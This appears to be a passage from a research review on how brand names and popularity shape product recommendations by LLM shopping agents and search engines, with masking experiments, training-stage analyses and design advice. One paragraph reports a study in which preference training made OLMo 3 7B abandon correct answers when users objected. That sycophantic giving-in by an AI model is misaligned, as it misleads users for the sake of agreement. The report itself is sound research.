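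Even a supporting page doesn't show that the brand came from the web. If a model remembers a brand and searches for it by name, the results will contain the name.

### Changing the names and the order of the sources

Chen and Koudas also ran controlled experiments on the last two steps, using GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with search off. One experiment gave the models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated their order. ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no position effect. A known brand's website can therefore benefit twice in ChatGPT, first by ranking higher in the search results and then by appearing earlier in what the model reads.

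To test the effect of brand names, the researchers prepared profiles of nine internet providers and ten software vendors. GPT-5.4 mini wrote each profile from the brand's own pages, using the same seven fields and a placeholder for the name. Each prompt contained a real question, five of these profiles and a short third-party text about each product. For each of 60 such sets, the researchers showed or hid the names of the brands and of the third-party publishers independently, which gave four versions. With two orders, two repetitions and two models, that makes 60 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,920 answers.

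Each answer put exactly three of the five products in its top three, so one brand could gain only if another lost, and the average change was always zero. Chen and Koudas therefore measured the typical size of the changes in either direction and divided it by the typical change between two runs of an identical prompt. Revealing the brand names changed the products' top-three rates 2.1 times as much as repeating the prompt did for ChatGPT's model, and 3.3 times as much for Gemini's. Revealing publishers' names had a smaller effect, at 1.3 and 1.6 times. The uncertainty intervals for both ratios lie above 1, so publishers' names made some difference, although the researchers say they "hardly" matter.

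A famous name wasn't always an advantage. When the prompt named Spectrum, a large cable company, the rate at which ChatGPT's model ranked it in the top three fell by 33 points. The rate rose by 12 points for Google Fiber and by 16 for Loopio, a small software vendor. The model may have learned that Spectrum mostly sells cable connections and ranked it lower for questions about fibre, although the facts in Spectrum's profile hadn't changed.

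A name can be reasonable evidence about things the page leaves out, but the design of a further test of 1,200 answers removed most of that justification. The researchers rotated the names among the profiles and told the models that the names were assigned at random and carried no information. A product with no advantage would reach the top three 60% of the time. The same profile reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. The gap for Gemini was 18 points. These gaps compare the most and least favoured names, so two typical brands would differ less, but the names clearly still affected the results despite the instruction.

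The leak test measured how often the models could still identify brands from the masked profiles. ChatGPT's model identified the well-known internet providers in 26% to 33% of attempts and Gemini's in 52% to 56%, against about 10% by chance. Hiding the names therefore only partly worked for these brands, particularly with Gemini. Neither model ever identified a software vendor, so recognition can't explain Loopio's gain. Brands whose names did better in the random assignment also tended to gain more when the prompt revealed their names, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

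### A market of small vendors

If the prior matters because of the model's existing brand knowledge, it should matter less where that knowledge covers few brands. ChatGPT's results in the software market mostly fit this prediction.

| ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 nano) | Home internet | Proposal software |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for which the model names a brand without search | 61–72% for large providers | 2–16% for tracked vendors |
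| Search queries with a brand the user didn't name | 28% | 3% |
| Citations to websites the model names without search | 47% | 32% |
| Increase in the odds of naming a brand when a cited third-party page names it | 4.2 times | 39.7 times |

In the software market, ChatGPT usually learned the vendors' names from its first round of search results. The last row suggests that a small vendor depends heavily on other websites mentioning it, but comparing odds exaggerates the contrast with large providers. If, to take invented starting points, a small vendor had a 1% chance of a mention and a large provider had a 40% chance, multiplying their odds by 39.7 and 4.2 would raise those chances to about 29% and 74%, respectively. The third-party page would then add 28 percentage points for the small vendor and 34 for the large one.

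Search also made the recommendations more stable. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to rank six vendors twice with identical prompts and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order. ChatGPT's model scored 0.36 from memory and 0.59 with search. Its ranking from memory was unstable, so search results could have more influence on it.

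Gemini's results complicate this account. Its model named the tracked vendors without search for 60% to 96% of the questions, although Chen and Koudas describe the vendors as brands that the models barely know. One model can be familiar with a company that other models barely know. The comparison also covers only two markets, with 55 questions in the smaller one, and the markets differ in much more than how well the models know the brands.

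### Popular brands with search on and off

Chen and Koudas asked what a model knows about particular brands. Monaco and colleagues looked at whether the engines name popular brands more often, and whether search changes this. Their audit, which preceded the page-signature experiment, used 80 Italian shopping questions, 20 from each of the same four sectors. They asked each question with no information about the buyer and with three different buyer descriptions, with search on and off, ten times on three engines:

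80 × 4 × 2 × 10 × 3 = 19,200 answers

The team used the same models as in the later experiment, except DeepSeek. They kept the 1,176 brands that at least one engine had mentioned five or more times in a sector. For each brand, they compared the share of answers that mentioned it with the number of Google searches for its name in Italy. The table shows how many more mentions per 100 answers were associated with each tenfold increase in searches. The last four rows show the only combinations of engine and sector in which search made a statistically significant difference.

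| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| All engines and sectors | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| GPT | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Gemini | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Perplexity | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Insurance on GPT | 0.71 | 1.52 |
| Insurance on Perplexity | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Sport on Perplexity | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Travel on GPT | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Most brands have low mention rates because they fit only a few of the questions in their sector, so an extra 0.87 mentions per 100 answers is not a trivial increase. With search on, the most popular fifth of brands received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions as the average brand, depending on the engine.

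The average link with popularity differed by 0.02 between search and no search, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.07, which is good evidence that search didn't greatly change it overall. But search strengthened the link in insurance on two engines, partly because Perplexity almost never named an insurer without searching. It weakened the link in sport on Perplexity and in travel on GPT.

Gemini also searched in only 44% of the calls where it could, so most of its "with search" answers came from memory too. When it did search, the figure was 0.95, compared with 1.34 without search. But Gemini chose when to search, so the questions it searched for may have differed from the others.

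Two similar totals can also have different causes. Popular brands may do well without search because the model was trained on text about them, and with search because more web pages recommend them. The audit can't show how much each cause contributes to the 0.89.

The audit also doesn't show that the engines prefer popularity for its own sake. Popular brands may have better products or be sold in more shops, and they often have wider ranges. Adidas could reasonably appear in answers about running shoes, football boots and padel rackets, while a company that makes only padel rackets fits one of the 20 sport questions, so it could appear in at most 5% of the answers. When Monaco and colleagues later kept the page the same, the more popular brand had no significant advantage over the less popular one. Quality, availability and range may therefore explain much of the link in the audit.

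### Brand names in GPT's first search

The first search query gives clearer evidence of the model's memory, because GPT writes it before seeing any results. The 80 questions name no brands, so any brand in that query must come from the model. In travel, GPT's first search already included the brand's name for 7% of the mentions of the least popular fifth of brands, compared with 45% for the most popular fifth. The team report a significant increase in only one other sector, insurance, from 1% to 8%.

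*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), another paper in Unusual's research series, reports a similar observation but interprets it differently. Between 60% and 71% of OpenAI's brand-specific queries appeared in the first batch of searches, which the paper treats as evidence that OpenAI's models anchor their recommendations in retrieval. Both interpretations can be true, because the model supplies the name and the search then finds pages about it. A page-masking test would miss the model's role in supplying the name.

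However, the brands didn't all come from memory. Monaco and colleagues found that when two answers to the same question used more similar search queries, the brands they recommended also overlapped more. They had expected that the answers might use different searches and sources but still recommend the same remembered brands. They measured overlap on a scale where 0 is typical of answers to different questions and 1 is typical of repeats of the same question. For GPT, an increase of 0.1 in the queries' cosine similarity (where 1 means identical) went with increases of 0.41 in source overlap and 0.36 in brand overlap. If memory alone determined the brands, the increase in brand overlap should have been close to zero.

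Two queries might look similar only because they contain the same brand names, so the team removed those names and measured the similarity again. The increase in brand overlap fell only from 0.36 to 0.31. This doesn't prove that the queries determined the brands. If GPT happens to approach one run as a search for something cheap, both its queries and its recommendations may move towards budget brands.

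Neither team tested the causal link by removing brand names from GPT's first query before it reached the search tool. If removing them made the popular brands appear less often in the results and in the answer, the names in the query would be responsible for part of those brands' advantage.

### When the buyer gives more information

Popular brands had less of an advantage when the team gave the engines a persona, a three-sentence description of the buyer's stage of life, experience and attitude to price. One persona described a parent of young children who had recently taken up sport and wanted to spend as little as possible.

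Without a persona, brands with ten times as many Google searches had 0.98 more mentions per 100 answers. The basic budget persona reduced this difference to 0.80. It was 0.85 with a version of the same person who cared more about quality or value, and 0.89 with a different buyer on a tight budget, although the reduction to 0.89 wasn't statistically significant. The reduction was largest in sport, where the budget persona cut the figure from 1.64 to 1.04 on GPT and from 2.02 to 1.19 on Gemini. But for insurance on GPT, a buyer who was willing to pay for quality strengthened the link with popularity, from 0.91 to 1.59.

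Part of the change may happen during the search. Outside insurance, the two budget personas led the engines to include a word about price in 86% to 96% of their searches, compared with 25% to 46% without a persona. The retrieved pages also changed. The model could also have used the buyer's budget when choosing among those pages, and the audit doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the different searches.

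Jack and colleagues also found that personas change the recommendations, but the most prominent brands were fairly resistant. They gave GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten different buyer descriptions, from the founder of a one-person company to a procurement executive. Changing the buyer replaced 20% to 29% of the recommended category leaders and 39% to 75% of the mid-sized brands. Some of this is probably ordinary variation, because the recommendations differed considerably even between runs with the same buyer, and the team didn't subtract that variation for each group of brands. Their personas also varied mainly in job, company size and country, whereas two of the three Italian personas asked for the lowest price, which may be a better reason to leave out a famous brand.

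## Which stage of training gives a model its brand preferences

If a model writes a brand into its first search query, or ranks a page higher because of the name on it, it must have learned about that brand in training. Masking experiments use finished models, so they can't show which stage of training produced the preference. Chu and Hou point to the earliest stage, describing their brand factor as everything a model learned about a brand "during pretraining". *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) presents evidence that a later stage matters too.

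### The brand a model names and the brand it recommends

Parikh asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers. The prompts contained no product information, so the answers reflect only what the models learned in training. Parikh asked for a single brand in three ways, using the verb "name", "choose" or "recommend". In a fourth version, the model first made a recommendation and then answered "Which one would you pick?"

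| What the model had to do | Answers that match the brand the model usually names | Categories (out of 42) where the most common brand differs from the one named |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 89% | – |
| Choose a brand | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend a brand | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend first, then pick one | 31% | 26 |

Models usually named Nike as a running shoe brand but recommended and picked Brooks. The most common answer also changed from Chrome to Firefox, from Delta to Singapore Airlines and from WhatsApp to Signal when models picked a brand instead of naming one. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because when Parikh split the naming answers in half, both halves had the same most common brand in every category.

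Parikh describes the brands the models picked as mostly smaller ones with a specialist following. That fits Brooks and the beer brand Sierra Nevada, but the models also picked Apple over Dell for laptops and Hyundai over Tesla for electric cars. In the other 16 categories, the most common brand didn't change. So models often don't recommend the best-known brand, but they don't simply favour obscure brands either.

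In the fourth version, the famous brand a model usually named still appeared in 83% of its recommendations, but when it appeared, the model picked it 37% of the time, not much more than the 30% expected from a random draw. A study that counts mentions would therefore make the famous brand look much stronger than one that counts purchases. This may partly explain why popular brands did well in Monaco and colleagues' audit of mentions but had no significant advantage over less popular ones on the same page.

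*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) reports a similar mixture. The six models it tested often left out large, established brands when the prompt gave only a product category. Further questions showed that a low recommendation rate didn't necessarily mean the model had little information about the brand. Still, Google search interest was the best predictor of how prominently the models recommended a brand.

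A shopping agent with web access could give different answers, but only if it searches. In a spot check, Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 a search tool and asked it the two-part question in all 42 categories, and it never used the tool.

### Comparing a model before and after each stage

Pretraining comes first and trains a model to predict the next word. The resulting base model is generally not yet suited to practical use, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on instructions paired with good answers. Preference optimisation trains it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Parikh's models went through a common version of this, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and then a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

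The Allen Institute for AI releases a copy, or checkpoint, of some of its models after each stage of training. Parikh compared the checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B. Each was given a list of three brands, including the one that the 102 models usually named and the one they usually picked. Parikh started the reply with "I'd pick" and calculated how probable each brand was as the next words. This works even for a base model, which can continue a sentence but may not answer a question.

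The table shows how strongly each checkpoint favoured the picked brand over the named one, averaged over the 26 categories where the two brands differ. A value of 50% would mean the checkpoint favoured neither. The 76% and 73% come from adding the published increases to the post-fine-tuning figures.

| Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Increase at DPO, in points (90% interval) |
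|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | 76% | 24 (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | 69% | 11 (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | 73% | 16 (7 to 25) |

Fine-tuning changed the figures by only 4 to 6 points, and not always in the same direction. DPO raised them in all three models, and reinforcement learning then left them about the same.

Parikh selected these 26 categories because finished models move away from the named brand in them, so an increase between the first and last checkpoints is unsurprising. The comparison is useful for showing when it happened. But part of the increase in the two OLMo models reversed a fall that occurred during fine-tuning. Measured from the base model, the increases are 18 points for OLMo 3 7B, 15 for Tulu and 10 for OLMo 3.1 32B.

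All three base models already leaned slightly towards the picked brand. When Parikh prompted Tulu's base model with "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples. After "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10. Pretraining had therefore linked Firefox with recommendations and Chrome with being well known, and DPO may have strengthened the first link.

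The timing is less certain than the table suggests. Parikh also had the models write out their picks from lists they had produced after fine-tuning. OLMo 3 7B, which had the largest increase in the table, wrote the picked brand 34% of the time after fine-tuning, 36% after DPO and 42% after reinforcement learning. Its written answers thus barely changed at DPO, although the other two models' answers did. When OLMo 3.1 32B recommended a brand directly instead of choosing from a list, much of its shift had already happened at fine-tuning.

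The three models also come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe, so they aren't three independent tests. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, another open model, rose from 58% to 79% between its base and final versions, but it has no intermediate checkpoints to show when the rise happened. All the questions were short and included no information about the buyer, whose needs might change the recommendation.

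### How preference training could change brand choices without brand examples

Parikh searched the preference data for requests for recommendations in the 26 categories and found almost none, which counts against the simplest explanation, that the data contained many answers recommending Brooks or Firefox. In OLMo 3's 260,000 pairs, the preferred answer named the picked brand first three times and the famous brand first five times. OLMo's fine-tuning data contained a few more examples, but these favoured the famous brand by 43 to 8. The search could have missed indirect associations, such as praise for privacy or craftsmanship in answers about other subjects.

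A similar shift happened outside shopping. Parikh took everyday categories from *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), an earlier study of one-word answers from 105 models. When OLMo 3 7B had to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto rose from 5% in the base model to 27% after fine-tuning and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. DPO may therefore teach a general idea of what makes a good choice, which the model then applies to brands.

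Parikh suspects that this idea comes from the judge models that decide which answers are better. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tulu's preference data, so Parikh tested whether DPO moved Tulu from its base model's favourite brand towards the brand GPT-4o recommends. It did, by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14). But the test used the current GPT-4o, not the 2024 version that rated the data.

Finished models tend to recommend the same brands, so a move towards GPT-4o's favourite could be part of a general move towards the brands that most models recommend. Parikh could separate the two effects by testing only categories where GPT-4o's favourite differs from the usual pick. A similar test on the OLMo models, with Qwen 3 32B as the presumed teacher, found changes of −4 and +3 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

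Preference labels can carry a hidden preference, at least in a laboratory. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) instructed a judge model to love a particular animal, then used it to rank number sequences written by a neutral model. They trained one copy of the neutral model on these rankings and another on the same rankings reversed. The two copies' preference for the judge's favourite animal differed by about 13 points for cats and lions, but only 1 for pandas. The team derived these rankings from the judge's internal probabilities. When the judge stated its choice in text instead, the effect was weaker and inconsistent, so the experiment gives only limited support to an explanation based on GPT-4o's ratings.

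The models that write the answers may matter more than the judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% at DPO, although the team found no examples of this behaviour in the preference data. Most of the increase came from the half of the data that had no judge. In that half, the preferred answer always came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from a much smaller Qwen model. The smaller model gave in to users far less often. Training on that half with the preferred and rejected answers swapped reduced the rate to 0.6%.

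The same swap would be a good test for brand preferences. If it made OLMo less likely to pick Brooks over Nike, the difference between the two sets of answers would have caused the change, even though almost none of the answers mention a running shoe.

### Why pretraining frequency is not enough

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that fine-tuning largely set models' positions on topics such as immigration, and that preference optimisation with standard data rarely changed them. They attribute this to the data, in which preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same values. By that reasoning, preference data with almost no brand comparisons should not have changed brand choices, so Parikh's result needs replication on models from other laboratories.

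DPO can also preserve what an earlier stage taught. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) first trained models to favour the survey answers of one American political party or the other. A second round of fine-tuning on a balanced set of answers removed the preference, but DPO on a balanced set left most of it in place. A brand preference in a finished model could therefore have begun at one stage and survived or grown at the next.

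How often a name appears in pretraining affects a model's judgment of its popularity. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the OLMo training text. They then asked the finished 7B and 32B models which of two names was more popular. For products, the rank correlation between the models' judgments and the counts was 0.65 for the 7B model and 0.72 for the 32B model.

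The sample included only the most and least frequently mentioned names, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Among the 200 most mentioned products, the correlation fell to 0.39 and 0.43. Even so, the finished models still identified which names were famous after DPO had shifted their recommendations towards other brands, so recognising a popular brand is separate from recommending it.

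A brand effect in a masking experiment shouldn't be attributed only to how often the name appeared in pretraining data, because it may also depend on the kinds of sentences the name appeared in and on what later training rewarded. Two shopping agents built on the same base model could have different brand priors. If a company increased its mentions on the web, both might recognize its name more reliably without either recommending it more often.

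But Parikh's models chose between names alone, so the study doesn't show that DPO changes a name's effect when the model sees a detailed product page. An experimenter could test this by repeating Monaco and colleagues' page test with each OLMo checkpoint.

### Removing the brand from the model instead of the page

Another approach leaves the page unchanged and tries to stop the model from using what it knows about a brand. *LLM Unbranding* (Ożóg, Wojciechowska and colleagues, 2026) tests this on four models and 20 famous brands, mainly because models that mention brands unnecessarily can create legal problems.

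The team first tried four existing "unlearning" methods, which change a model's weights. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making the correct answers to questions about the brand less probable. They trained each model on about 100 prompts related to a brand, along with general material that the model should still handle correctly.

Their own method, MUTE, doesn't change the weights. It searches for a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before each question. One model writes up to 24 possible instructions, and another judges the answers that each one produces. The five best instructions become the starting point for the next round, for a maximum of 96 over four rounds. The score for each instruction is

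score = 2 × (1 − L) × R / ((1 − L) + R)

where L is the share of answers to brand questions that reveal the brand and R is the share of correct answers to unrelated questions. An instruction that made the model refuse every question would hide the brand perfectly but score zero, because R would be zero.

The table gives the range across the four models. The fixed instruction is a simple handwritten prompt telling the model not to mention the brand.

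| Method | Names the brand | Includes a recognisable brand feature | Names any brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47–60% | 37–42% | 72–79% |
| Four methods that change the weights | 35–59% | 23–43% | 56–79% |
| Fixed instruction | 3–20% | 20–23% | 18–35% |
| MUTE | 1–9% | 10–22% | 14–16% |

The second column measures what the team call textual trade dress, the features that identify a brand without its name. For Nike, these include the swoosh, "Just Do It", Air Max and the founder Phil Knight. A judge model checks whether each answer contains at least one feature from the brand's list. This doesn't test whether a reader could identify the brand from the answer, and some features are not very distinctive, such as "Turbo" for Porsche. But the lists could help anyone masking a product page make the brand harder to recognize once its name is removed.

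The methods that change the weights had little effect on brand mentions, so the experiment doesn't show that a brand can be reliably removed from a model's weights. MUTE worked much better, but the model keeps its brand knowledge and follows an instruction not to reveal it. The instruction also seems to discourage brand names in general. Ożóg and colleagues read the low figures in the last column as a sign of selective removal, but a model that avoided all brands would produce low figures too. A shopping agent that also avoided naming the target's rivals would be of little use.

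The team used 867 recommendation prompts to check whether the answer mentions the brand or one of its features, and 2,039 multiple-choice prompts to test factual knowledge. They didn't have the model choose between products with different prices, ratings or specifications. A model could follow MUTE's instruction and still put the Nike page first, as long as it didn't write "Nike". Chen and Koudas found that names still affected rankings even when they told the models the names were random, so an instruction to hide a name may not stop the model from using it.

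An experimenter could test whether MUTE's instruction reduces the brand effect or only how often the model writes the name. The model would see five product pages labelled A to E and answer with a letter, so that it could choose a product without naming the brand. The experimenter would run both the real-name and masked arms with and without the instruction.

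## How the designs compare and where masking fails

Researchers also hide brand names to study other questions. *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) tested what makes a model cite one product review over another. The researchers used GPT-4o to collect 100 reviews in 50 product categories and replace every brand, model and publisher name with an invented alias. GPT-4o then wrote pairs of versions of a review that differed in one factor, such as whether the review gave a price.

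Six models received these pairs, presented as web search results, then answered a shopper's question and cited their sources. Across 252,000 trials covering 18 factors, all six favoured the source that came first in the list, stayed on topic, stated a price or had a recent date. The paper describes these four effects as odds ratios above 100, but the odds ratios for price are between about 6 and 36 in four of the six models. Formatting made no consistent difference.

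These trials can't measure a brand effect because none used the real names. In the published example, both versions describe the same product under the same alias, so even a real name wouldn't have favoured either one. The aliases are still useful because a model that recognised a real vacuum cleaner might fill in a missing price from memory. The researchers checked 300 of the 1,440 pairs by hand and found no leftover names, so probably no more than about 1% of the pairs had any. But checking for names doesn't show whether a model would recognise the product from its specifications.

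### Masked labels on live web pages

Kong and colleagues ran LIVE-GEO, their web test of fictional brands, with and without a mask. Without the mask, each product's name combined its brand with the label of the method that had rewritten its page, such as "CORE" or "Statistics Addition". For the masked run, the team replaced the six labels with short aliases such as Luma and Tavi, shuffled separately for each brand. ChatGPT ranked both sets of pages, and all prices were equal.

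| Version of the page | First place, original labels | First place, aliases | Positions gained under aliases (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 83.8% | 76.3% | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.06) |
| Statistics Addition | 12.5% | 21.3% | 0.60 (0.29 to 0.91) |
| E-GEO | 3.8% | 2.5% | −0.48 (−0.73 to −0.24) |
| C-SEO | 0% | 0% | −0.14 (−0.35 to 0.08) |
| AgenticGEO | 0% | 0% | 0.01 (−0.20 to 0.23) |
| Unedited original | 0% | 0% | 0.16 (0.05 to 0.29) |

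The mask had little effect on which page won. The masked and unmasked runs had the same winner for 78.8% of the brands, compared with 80% for two unmasked runs under identical conditions. The average ranks changed more clearly. Statistics Addition may have gained from the mask because its method fills a page with figures, many of them unsupported, and its name draws attention to them. That explanation is a guess, and the mask also changed the web addresses and disabled some links, which could also have affected the ranks.

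All the brands in LIVE-GEO are fictional, so the results don't measure a prior for any real brand. They do show that a label can affect a ranking even if the label isn't a brand.

### What each experiment can identify

The table compares the main experiments.

| Experiment | Names that change | Replacement | What stays fixed | Outcome | Effect it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besbes and colleagues (ACES) | None | – | Each product's name, title and picture | Choice from eight | Price, rating, tags and position; the name's effect stays mixed with the product's |
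| Cherep and colleagues (ABxLab) | None | – | Each product's name and description | Choice from two | Price, rating, order and nudges |
| Chu and Hou | All but one brand in each list | Invented brands | Specifications, or a controlled gap between them | Choice from two or ten; rank | Familiarity effect and unknown-name penalty combined |
| Monaco and colleagues | Every name on one page | Other real brands or an invented one | The page's facts and four rival pages | Rank among five | Familiarity, popularity and product-name effects |
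| Khan and colleagues | The shop | Another real shop | Product, price and description | Choice from two | Preference between shops |
| Song and colleagues | The source and its address | A neutral phrase or another source's address | The result's other text | Share of results chosen | Effect of the displayed source |
| Chen and Koudas | All brands; separately, all publishers | Placeholders or one another's names | Product profiles | Top three of five | Typical size of a name's effect, up or down |
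| Parikh | None | – | The product category | Brand named or picked | Difference between naming a brand and picking one |
| Vishwakarma and colleagues | All brands, models and publishers, in every trial | Invented aliases | Everything except one factor | First source cited | Content and position effects, but no brand effect |
| Kong and colleagues | Labels of six page versions | Shuffled aliases | Text, specifications and price | Rank among six | Effect of the labels |

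### How a 100% win rate fits with a gain of 0.44 positions

When Chu and Hou had agents choose among ten identical products, known brands won every trial. In Monaco and colleagues' study, the true brand and product name moved the page by only 0.44 positions. The same brand prior could produce both results.

Suppose a known name adds 1 point to a product's score, and the model always ranks products by score. Among ten products that are otherwise equal, the known brand wins every time. Now suppose the product is near the middle of a group of five, and the scores of its four rivals fall at random over a 9-point range. The extra point moves it past a rival only if that rival was less than 1 point ahead, which has a probability of 1/9. The expected gain is

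4 × 1/9 ≈ 0.44 positions

The name adds the same point in both cases, but in the second the products are further apart.

The two studies also measure the result on different scales, one in rank positions and the other in win rates. A page's rank is 1 plus the number of rivals above it. With four rivals, a gain of 0.44 positions means the page's chance of beating an average rival rose by 11 percentage points (0.44 / 4), from about 34% to 45%. When Chu and Hou paired a real brand with an invented one and gave both good specifications, the real brand won about 97% of the time, 47 percentage points above an even split.

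Even the 100% depends on the model receiving all ten products. In a small additional test, Chu and Hou added a simple search step that passed the model only the five listings whose text was most similar to the buyer's request. The real brand's listing ranked 8.5th out of ten on average. When all the descriptions were neutral, it never reached the model, and its share of recommendations fell from 100% to 0%. When the search passed on all ten listings, the share returned to 100%. Commercial search systems are more complicated, but the test shows that a model's strong preference for a brand can have no effect on the final answer if an earlier step filters the brand out.

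### Masks that leak

A model may recognise a product after its name is gone, as happened in 38% of Monaco and colleagues' tests. Suppose the model recognises the brand in a share *r* of trials and then gives the masked page the brand's full advantage. The experiment would measure

measured effect = (1 − r) × true effect

If *r* were 0.38, a measured effect of 0.44 positions would imply a true effect of 0.71. Recognition during the ranking is at most 38%, so 0.71 is roughly the largest true effect that this kind of leak could reduce to 0.44.

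Before the main experiment, the experimenter should ask each model to identify every masked page, then either drop the pages it recognises or report them separately. Removing more detail from a page makes it harder to recognise but can also change the product described. An experimenter can safely replace the trade name of a shoe's foam with "cushioned midsole", but shouldn't remove the mention of cushioning. The real-name arm needs the same edits, or the two arms will differ in more than the name.

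Names can also remain outside the visible text. Kong and colleagues replaced labels in titles, reviews, links and page metadata, gave the masked pages uninformative addresses, and disabled navigation to the unmasked versions. An agent with web access might still find an unmasked copy through a search, so the experimenter should block searches or check the search log.

Photographs can also reveal a brand. For a test with pictures, *A Cue's Hidden Price* used generated images of unbranded products, and a second model rejected any with text, a logo or a watermark. A shop or seller's name can also give a brand away, particularly when the brand sells its own products. The safest check is to search the exact input the agent receives, rather than the page as a person sees it.

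### Invented names that aren't neutral

An invented name can make a product sound better or worse. Chu and Hou's invented sunscreens include PureShield and EcoSun Essence, which suggest protection and natural ingredients. Monaco and colleagues used names with less obvious meanings, such as Trevalda for flight insurance and Zorvane for padel rackets. But they used only one invented name per question, so an unfortunate choice could change that question's result.

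To reduce this problem, the experimenter can prepare several invented names for each product and rotate them. Testing ten invented names on ten identical products would show how neutral the names are. If they are neutral, each should win about 10% of the time, and over 400 trials in balanced order each one's share would usually fall between 7% and 13%, so a name that wins 25% isn't neutral. *A Cue's Hidden Price* avoids the problem by adding the marketing claim under test to each of two invented products equally often, so any preference for one product's name cancels out.

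Even a neutral name is unknown, so obscure real brands also belong in the lists to help separate a penalty for unknown names from a preference for famous brands.

Adding "buy nothing" to the choices would test the penalty more directly. If every product had an invented name, the penalty could make the model choose "buy nothing" more often than it does with recognised brands. Chu and Hou's prompts required a recommendation, so the model couldn't reject every product.

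### Pages that don't fit their new brand

A page for an ASICS shoe may do worse under Nike's name because the name doesn't match the page, even if the model favours Nike. Monaco and colleagues dealt with this by comparing two wrong brands with each other and by using each brand's own product names where they could.

A larger design could estimate the mismatch instead of only cancelling it. The experimenter would put each of five real names on each of five pages, giving 25 combinations, and fit the model

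score = page + name + match

where "match" is an extra amount that applies only when the name belongs to the page. In 20 of the 25 combinations it doesn't. This separates Nike's general advantage from the benefit of having Nike's name on Nike's own page, as long as the mismatch costs every brand about the same. Pages with few features unique to one brand make that assumption safer.

### Ties, positions and changes over time

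Tests with exactly tied products exaggerate how much a brand prior matters in practice, so the experimenter should vary the rival's advantage in small steps and report how often the agent switches at each one. The steps should include advantages smaller than 0.1 stars, the size at which Chu and Hou's models often switched. Real listings from a shop would then show how often its products are close enough for the brand name to determine the choice.

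Balancing the order of the products doesn't reveal a brand preference in a model that almost always chooses the first one. *A Cue's Hidden Price* left Llama-3.1-8B out of its comparisons between models because it chose the first product in about 97% of trials. Reporting results separately for each position reveals this behaviour.

Live services can also change between runs. When Kong and colleagues used a separate random order for each brand, Gemini put CORE's page first for 82.5% of the brands at equal prices. The figure fell to 23.8% when CORE came last for every brand, and to only 28.8% when it came first for every brand. CORE's own position can't explain this. If it came in each of the six positions equally often in the random orders, its average success rate in the other four would have to be about 111%:

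(6 × 82.5 − 23.8 − 28.8) / 4 ≈ 111%

The order of the other pages may have mattered, or Gemini may have behaved differently during those runs. An experimenter who runs all the real-name trials on Monday and all the masked trials on Friday could mistake such a change for a brand effect. Alternating between real-name and masked trials avoids this.

### Stating a brand effect in money

A choice rate can't exceed 100%, so it may hide large differences between strong effects. *A Cue's Hidden Price* shows this for short marketing claims. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the claim at least 95% of the time under six of the conditions. To find out how strong each effect was, the team raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above its rival's, until the model chose it only half the time. They call this premium the price-equivalent:

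price-equivalent = smallest premium at which P(choose the product with the claim) ≤ 50%

Across the six conditions, the price premium ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Ranking claims by premium can give a different order from ranking them by win rate at equal prices. "Only a few left in stock" won 95% of equal-price trials but was worth only a 1.6% premium. A product that "9 out of 10 buyers keep", against a rival that "1 out of 10 buyers returns", won only 72% of trials but was worth a 22.3% premium.

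The study didn't price brand names, but its method would work for them. The experimenter would show the model two product pages that were identical except for the brand name, one known and one invented, and raise the price of the known brand. If the model switched to the invented brand at a 10% premium on a $20 moisturiser, the known name would be worth about $2.

Chu and Hou's threshold of a 7.3% discount for the invented brand is a rough figure of this kind. At that discount, the known brand costs about 7.9% more than its rival (1 / 0.927 = 1.079). *A Cue's Hidden Price* points out that Chu and Hou tested the authority claim and the discount in separate experiments and then matched the results. This criticism doesn't apply to the 7.3%, because those trials tested brand directly against price. But they tested no discounts between zero and 10%, whereas *A Cue's Hidden Price* uses steps of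 2% at the lower end.

The price-equivalent also depends on how much a model cares about price. In a simple model of choice,

price-equivalent = pull of the name / price sensitivity

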